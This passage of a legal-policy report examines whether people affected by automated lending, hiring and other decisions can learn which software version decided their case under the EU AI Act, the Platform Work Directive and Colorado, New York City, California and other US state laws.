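The main part of the database should be public, free and searchable, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A rejected loan applicant who knew the name of the lender's AI product could find its instructions for use, its declaration of conformity and a short description of its inputs and logic.

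The system's name may be harder to find, because public authorities must register which systems they use but private deployers can choose whether to. The developer must keep each entry up to date, but Annex VIII does not require old entries to stay visible. Someone contesting a two-year-old refusal might therefore find only the current version.

Under *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public section. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see this section, and it does not include a description of the systems' inputs and logic. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are registered nationally.

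A developer can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Annex III list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must still register the system. The original Act also required a short summary of the developer's reasons, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted this requirement. The public can now see which exemption the developer relied on but not why it thought the exemption applied. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

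### Notice and explanation

Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", even if the system only assists a human decision-maker. If this rule had covered Mobley's job applications, every employer that screened him with such a system would have had to tell him so, but not which feature or version it used. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace.

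The right to an explanation is in *Article 86*. A person can use it if:

1. the deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III;
2. the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
3. the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the decision's "main elements" and "the role of the AI system" in reaching it.

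Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure systems, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR, because an automated score had effectively decided her case. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, written shortly before the Act was adopted, questioned how much the new right adds if the GDPR already contains one, but argued that it could still be useful.

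Article 86 adds most when a person makes the final decision because, unlike the GDPR right, it requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. If the system's score was part of the basis for refusing a loan, the lender could no longer avoid explaining the refusal by showing that a loan officer had considered the whole file.

### Could the explanation include the version?

Article 86 does not mention the version, but its purpose may sometimes require disclosing it. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to recognise breaches of the Act, because otherwise their right to complain to a regulator would be ineffective. One possible breach is using a version that the developer has substantially changed but not reassessed. An applicant who doesn't know the version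 has little reason to suspect this. However, BEUC's own list of what to disclose covers the system's purpose, the data and how they led to the result, but not the version.

The phrase "the role of the AI system" gives the applicant little basis for demanding to know which version was used. A system's role is what it does in the procedure, such as ranking candidates for a recruiter, and versions 1 and 2 of the lending program have the same role. The EU's legislators put the word "version" in Annex IV but not in Article 86, which suggests they did not intend to require that explanations identify the version. The deployer, which has to give the explanation, may not know which version ran on a vendor's server.

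"Main elements" could sometimes include a change between versions. For a first-time applicant with a score of 56, the main elements would be the two late payments, the three years in the job and the cut-off of 58. Adding "version 2" would explain nothing. But if the same applicant had passed under version 1 a month earlier with an identical record, the new weight would be the only reason for the different result. An explanation that left it out would be misleading, so a court could reasonably require the lender to disclose the change. The lender could do this without giving a version number.

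### Complaining to an authority

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority can demand the technical documentation and, if the documentation and testing are not enough to assess compliance, the source code. It could therefore check whether the lender used the version the developer had assessed, but the complainant has no right to see what the authority obtains.

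Bodies that enforce equality law can also get access, but since the 2026 amendment they have to request documents through the market surveillance authority. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. An equality body investigating whether version 2 refuses more women than version 1 could use the documentation to find out what changed between them.

The Commission's AI Office regulates some systems, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a hiring assistant from a company that makes language models. The amendment allows the AI Office to order such a developer to keep all the data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. The order could preserve an old model that the developer would otherwise delete. National authorities still supervise outside customers that use the system.

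### When an update makes a system legally new

A developer must put a system through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the developer's duties. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the developer determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

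The change from version 1 to version 2 of the lending program would probably not count as substantial, because version 2 has the same purpose and may be just as accurate overall. An update like the small one in the retraining experiment, which changed 2.9% of a credit model's predictions, could therefore go ahead without a new assessment or notice to anyone affected.

The high threshold has a good reason behind it, since developers fix bugs and retrain models often, and a full assessment each time would discourage improvements. But the developer decides whether a change crosses the threshold, and for most uses in Annex III it also carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body. New York's DNA laboratory also considered its change minor. Under the Act, an authority could find a change below the threshold in the technical documentation if the developer considered it "relevant" enough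 to record, but the people affected by the change could not.

If the instructions for use let deployers choose the cut-off score, a lender that raises it from 58 to 61 may not have modified the system. Applicants scoring 58 to 60 would now fail, but the developer's documentation would not change.

### The postponed dates and older systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late, and the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026.

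| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| General date for the Act, including Article 86 on paper | August 2, 2026 |
| Classification, documentation, logging and notice for Annex III systems | December 2, 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The new date for Annex III applies to employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

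The right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A person refused a loan today could still argue that the right already exists, because the amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86 and credit scoring is on the Annex III list.

An exemption for older systems weakens the argument further. When a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start, its developer and deployers take on the Act's duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The ban on certain practices applies regardless. According to the amendment's recitals, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt if the design stays the same. A lender could therefore install the lending program in 2027 and still be using it in 2032 without owing applicants an explanation under Article 86.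 Applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

The version history can therefore determine whether a person has any rights under the Act. Under Recital 177, a significant design change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. To show that such a change had taken place, an applicant would need to know what the developer had changed since December 2027. But the developer of an exempt system does not have to write the technical documentation that would record these changes.

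### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned to make such evidence easier to obtain in court. Under its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, a person seeking compensation for harm caused by a high-risk AI system would first have asked the developer or deployer for evidence about the system. If the company refused, a court could have ordered disclosure, provided the claimant had presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve evidence.

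The order could have covered only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless it proved otherwise. A claimant could have used this procedure to request logs and version records but, like Mobley, would have needed a plausible account of what the software did before seeing them.

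In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claimants now depend on national rules of evidence, which in many European countries give them access to less evidence than American discovery does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, also lets courts order disclosure and covers software. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone who was refused a loan or a job.

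### What platform workers get

People who work through apps have stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. It covers companies such as Uber and Ola.

A platform must tell workers which kinds of decisions its automated systems make or support. It must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance and how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the result. Workers are entitled to this information by their first working day and whenever they ask for it. The platform must inform them again before making changes that affect their working conditions.

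This last duty is the closest these EU laws come to requiring that individuals be told about a new version. If a platform starts giving more weight to cancelled rides when it allocates work, it should tell drivers in advance. A driver could then tell whether a drop in income began with the update, even without a version number. But the platform could still make a technical change without announcing it if it believes the change has no effect on working conditions.

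The directive also gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, so a platform cannot avoid explaining a decision by adding a human reviewer. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

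If the dispute reaches court, the judge can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information. A deactivated driver could therefore ask for the version and settings of the software that flagged the account. A rejected loan applicant has no equivalent right under the AI Act.

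## US state laws and Colorado's right to a version number, 2021 to 2027

The EU AI Act makes developers record a system's version, mostly in documents that only regulators can see. Some American states and cities have begun to give the people affected more of this information. New York City started with job applicants, and from January 2027 Colorado will let people ask for the version number.

### New York City's dated audits

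New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, restricts employers' use of automated tools to screen candidates. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and the audited tool's "distribution date". It must also tell candidates, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

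The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 120 of 300 women (40%), the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

The city's rules define the distribution date as the date the employer began using the tool, so it does not work as a rough version label. An audit, however, is evidence only about the version tested. If an employer installs a tool in January, an auditor tests it in March and the developer retrains it in June, the employer's website could still show the January date. A candidate rejected in October would have no way of telling that the audit covered an older model. The city's DNA laboratory had created the same kind of mismatch when it changed its program after validating it.

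Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for a 2024 study, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They called the result "null compliance", because a missing audit can mean that the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided for itself that its tool falls outside the law's definition.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but DiNapoli's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, though candidates who get no notice of a tool have little reason to complain about it.

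### How Colorado dropped the reasons and added the version

Colorado's first statute on automated decisions, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, would have covered far more than hiring. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to state the principal reasons, how much the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of the data, but not the system's name or version. Deployers would also have had to reassess a system's risks every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

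The legislature postponed that Act to June 2026 and then replaced it. Sponsors introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only one senator and six representatives voted against it on final passage. The new Act drops the earlier Act's risk assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

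The new statute also leaves out the principal reasons, although the attorney general's draft rules would restore them.

| What a refused person learns | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Draft rules, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principal reasons | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, "with specificity" |
| Name, version and developer | No | On request | On request, at once through a link |
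| Types and sources of data | Yes | On request | On request, with each source named |
| The person's score | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, if it was a principal reason |

Under the text of the statute alone, a refused borrower could learn that "version 2" was used in the decision without learning that late payments were the problem. Most people would find the reason more useful because, unlike a version number, it can point to a wrong entry in their records. The draft rules matter because they would give people both the version number and the reason.

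### What the statute lets people ask for

The Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology broadly, as technology that processes personal data and computes an output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The EU AI Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but Colorado's definition has no such general exception, so it could cover a lending formula that a person wrote. Colorado's Act applies if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

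The deployer must give notice before it uses such a system, but a prominent public notice is enough. That could be as vague as the "may use AI" statements that leave job applicants guessing. The more useful duty is in section 1704(3), which applies after an adverse outcome. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must provide:

1. a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it;
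2. a simple way to request the system's name, its version number "if applicable", its developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used;
3. an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and to have a human review the decision.

The version number is therefore not in the notice itself, and people who don't follow the instructions won't see it. A deployer must supply the details only as far as the developer has given it the necessary information. The Act largely addresses this limitation by requiring developers to give deployers what they reasonably need to answer such requests.

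Lenders can combine this notice with the one that federal credit law requires, as long as the combined notice meets Colorado's requirements. They will therefore have to add instructions for obtaining the model's name and version, which federal law has never required. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, objected in its July comments that the Act duplicates federal consumer law. The objection is fair about the reasons for a refusal but not about the version number. Lenders may have a better argument under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which overrides some state rules on notices about credit reports.

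The words "if applicable" excuse a deployer whose system has no version number. The Act neither requires anyone to create a version number nor defines the term. A company that builds a hiring product on another firm's language model might number only its own product, so rejected candidates could receive "version 4.2" both before and after the underlying model changed.

### Who has to keep the version history

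Developers must keep compliance records for at least three years after creating them. Under section 1702(4), these records "include" version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates. Under section 1703, deployers must keep compliance records for three years after each decision, but these "may include" version identifiers and changelogs "as applicable".

The weaker wording matters because only the deployer's records can connect a version to a particular person. A lender could argue that "may" makes recording the version optional. The applicant could reply that the lender must keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, and that it cannot show it gave the right version number without a record of which version it used. The applicant's reading fits the Act as a whole better, but the legislature used a firmer word for developers one section earlier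 and was presumably aware of the difference.

The gap is wider for software that companies build for themselves. The Act's definition of "developer" excludes anyone who builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to others for consequential decisions. A bank that scores applicants with its own model would seem to fit this exclusion, which would make it only a deployer, with no firm duty to keep version identifiers or a changelog. If it never numbers its models, it can answer that a version number is not applicable.

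The two retention periods also start at different times. Suppose a developer writes the changelog for version 2 in February 2027, and a lender still uses version 2 to refuse an applicant in March 2030. The lender must keep its records until March 2033, but the developer could have deleted the changelog a month before the refusal. Three years is still much longer than the six months that the EU AI Act protects logs. Neither law expressly requires anyone to keep a working copy of the old model.

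### Which changes count as updates

Developers must notify deployers of a "material update" within a reasonable time. A patch, release or new version, including a change to parameters or default settings, is material if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs, performance or intended use. Cosmetic changes and bug fixes without such an effect do not count.

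The change from version 1 to version 2 of the lending program would probably qualify, because version 2 takes two more points off an applicant's score for each late payment. It would probably not be a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. A routine retraining that changes 2.9% of predictions, like the small update in the experiment on credit data, is harder to classify. A developer that looks only at overall accuracy may consider it immaterial, but the people whose results changed would disagree.

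The developer owes this notice to deployers, not to the people they assess. It can comply by publishing release notes, provided it tells each deployer about them directly. The version number then becomes much more useful, because a refused applicant or a lawyer can look up what changed. But if a lender only raises its own cut-off, the developer has updated nothing, so the change will not appear in the release notes.

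### Secrecy, review and enforcement

Section 1704(5) lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done so. A bare version number is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, so the exception is more likely to affect explanations of how a score works.

A person who is refused can ask the deployer how to correct inaccurate personal data and request human review, though the review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The reviewer also needs to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the reviewer which version produced it.

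Knowing the version number could decide the outcome when a lender scores an application again. Suppose a lender using version 2 refused an applicant with four years in the job because the file wrongly listed three late payments instead of two, giving a score of 60 − 24 + 16 = 52. With the record corrected, the applicant would pass under version 2 with 60 − 16 + 16 = 60. But if the lender has since moved to version 3, which subtracts 10 points for each late payment, the corrected score is 60 − 20 + 16 = 56 and the applicant fails again. Unlike US credit law, the Act requires reconsideration of the decision, but it doesn't specify which version the lender should use. An applicant who knows that the lender originally used version 2 can at least ask for the same version.

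If the lender ignores the request, the applicant can't sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by treating breaches as violations of Colorado's consumer protection law. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so small a budget, the office will probably pursue patterns of violations rather than most individual refusals.

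The Act leaves other claims intact, and the disclosures may be more useful in those. A Colorado applicant who had collected the names and versions disclosed after several rejections could include them in a discrimination complaint before discovery began, which Derek Mobley could not do when he sued Workday. In such a case, the Act divides fault between developer and deployer, so both would have reason to establish whether a new release or the deployer's settings caused the harm.

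### Decisions outside the Act

The Act covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It does not list criminal sentencing, parole or bail, so Eric Loomis could not have used it to ask which version of COMPAS had scored him, and neither could a parole applicant in a situation like those in New York. Idaho's pretrial statute covers risk scores for bail but not for loans or jobs.

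Exemptions remove much of what the list seems to include. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Among organizations and professionals covered by federal health privacy law, health insurers and most Colorado hospitals and doctors are also exempt from the main duties, except when they act as employers. A patient whose insurer stopped paying for nursing care based on a program like nH Predict would therefore usually have no right under this Act to the program's version number. The Act also excludes fraud prevention, which could exempt a system like the French family-benefits score.

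### The fight over the rules

The Act directs the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on the disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, on August 11, 2026.

The August draft would require deployers to give specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards or policies." If a fact such as a credit score of 580 led to an automatic refusal, the deployer would have to disclose that. A deployer would also violate the Act if it could not explain how the system had influenced the decision or used the person's data. This requirement resembles the French Constitutional Council's rule for public bodies and would be hard to meet without a record of versions.

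The draft included two alternative tests for "materially influence". Both presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the deployer rebut the presumption. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), the tests differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and companies would probably find the second test easier to satisfy. In July, CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, had asked for a higher threshold closer to California's.

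Weiser's office had planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It released the interim draft on October 6 and chose the second test. The fullest public criticism from business came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected to several provisions.

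One was the interim draft's presumption that an output influenced the decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it is consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true, as the university admissions experiment suggests. But the deployer knows how its staff work and the applicant does not, so it is reasonable to make the deployer produce the evidence.

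The deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information, or that the deployer consistently applied a hard cut-off. The second ground makes sense for a minimum income, because an applicant below it would fail regardless of the software's output. It should not cover a cut-off on the software's score, because that would exempt decisions like that of the loan officer who cannot approve anyone with a score of 580.

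Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people. That would exempt hand-written lending formulas and much benefits software from the Act. Colorado's history is an argument against this exclusion, since the 900 incorrect rules Danielle Citron found in the state's benefits system were all fixed criteria set by people.

The interim draft treats a system's final score or ranking as personal data that a person may request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. The two applicants in the lending example did this by comparing their scores. But federal law already requires lenders to disclose many credit scores, and the danger is greatest for fraud scores, which the Act excludes.

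The Chamber had a stronger practical case on data sources. The draft requires deployers to name each source, including a data broker's own sources, which a small landlord may have no way to find out. But a tenant who learns only that the landlord used "public records" does not know which court or database to ask for a correction. Requiring deployers to name their immediate source, and to pass on whatever that source discloses about its own suppliers, would address much of the problem.

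The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26. At the hearing, technology companies, banks and other businesses asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's office had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least a year because such a promise does not restrict later enforcement. That concern is more pressing because Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

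Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, who asked for reasons specific to each decision. Telling a candidate that an employer considered "employment information" gives the candidate nothing to investigate. If the notice stated that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the candidate could challenge the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it, all without a version number.

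Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the Act takes effect, which leaves companies little time to build the process for answering requests.

### Would a page naming the current version be enough?

A lender might prefer to answer every request with a single web page, and the August draft seems to encourage this. It requires the system's name and version number to appear as soon as the person follows a link, and its example of compliance is a page with all the required information. It does not explicitly require the page to show the version used on the date of the decision.

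Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on March 1 under version 2, then installs version 3 on March 20 and updates the page. The applicant, who has two late payments and three years in the job, opens the link in April. The notice gives a score of 56, but version 3 would give 60 − 20 + 12 = 52. If the applicant finds the release notes for version 3, the 56 will look like a mistake, although the lender calculated it correctly under version 2.

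The Act is better read as entitling the applicant to the number of the version that was used, because the duty arises from a particular adverse decision and the request is for information about the system that influenced it. The August draft also requires every disclosure to be accurate and not misleading, and a page with the wrong version would not meet that requirement. The lender could defend the page by citing the Act's definition of a material update as a new version "of a covered ADMT". This implies that the system remains the same covered technology from one version to the next, so its version number could mean the current one.

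The final rules could settle the matter in one sentence. A lender could then comply with a page that lists each version and its dates of use, or with a personal link to the details of one decision. Dates would not be enough if the lender ran two versions at once, as companies often do when they test a new model. The lender would need a record of which version it used for each applicant, which the weak wording of section 1703 may not require.

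### California: more about the rule, for fewer people

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a system replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Unlike Colorado's law, the rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

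People covered by the California rules can learn more about the calculation. They can request the system's purpose, its output about them, how the business used that output, and how the system processed their information, including the parameters. If the rules covered the lending program, the applicant might learn the weight of 8 and the score of 56, though the business can withhold trade secrets. The rules do not require the business to disclose a version number. The business must also let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a human, with exceptions for some uses in hiring and admissions.

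California's rules may help job applicants and tenants more than borrowers, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law. The rules also give companies a reason to have a qualified person genuinely review each decision, since they don't apply when that happens. In Colorado, the same company may still owe a notice if the score influenced that person.

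Separate California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data about applicants and the resulting outputs. An expert would need both this data and the model to re-run a decision.

### Naming the program in police reports

California requires police to name their software in one situation, when they use AI to write reports. Some officers use language models to draft reports from their body camera audio. Under Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, a report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and identify each program used. The officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report. The agency must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the official report, with an audit trail showing who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

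The law requires disclosure of the program's name but not its version. For most defendants, the draft is better evidence than either, because a lawyer can compare it with the recording and the final report and ask the officer about every difference. Even an expert with the right version might not be able to recreate the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed its report-writing product, Draft One, not to keep the original draft.

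### Names, reasons and inventories in other states

Several states require disclosure of a system's name but not its version. Laws passed by Vermont in 2022 and Connecticut in 2023 require the state to publish an inventory of the automated systems its agencies use, including each system's name and vendor. A person who is refused a benefit can use the inventory to find out which systems the agency has, but not which one processed their claim.

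Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Draft rules from the state's human rights department would require employers to name the product and its developer. Connecticut's new AI statute began to apply on October 1, 2026. One of its first requirements is that employers disclose in certain layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

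Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets a person question the result of automated profiling that led to a serious decision and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also explain what the person could have done to get a different result and what they could do in future. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, the person can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

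This is close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, and it would help the applicant with a mistaken late payment more than a version number would. It also has the same weakness, because it is accurate only for the version it describes.

### xAI's lawsuit and federal pre-emption

In April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado over the 2024 Act, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Mills reported in October that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The 2024 Act's right to reasons has formally applied since June 30, and the 2026 Act does not replace the 2024 Act until January 1, 2027. But people refused a job or a loan in the meantime cannot count on the state to enforce that right.

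Replacing the 2024 Act removes much of what xAI was challenging, particularly the duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A requirement to disclose a version number would be easier to defend, because American courts generally give governments more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements from businesses than to regulate their other speech. A challenge to the rules on explanations and inferences might have a better chance, since those rules require more from companies than a fact they already have.

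President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could displace Colorado's right to a version number even if it required nothing comparable, but the Commission's authority to adopt one is doubtful.

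An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to override one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Zweifel-Keegan wrote on November 20, 2026 that Colorado's Act and California's rules were due to take effect on January 1.
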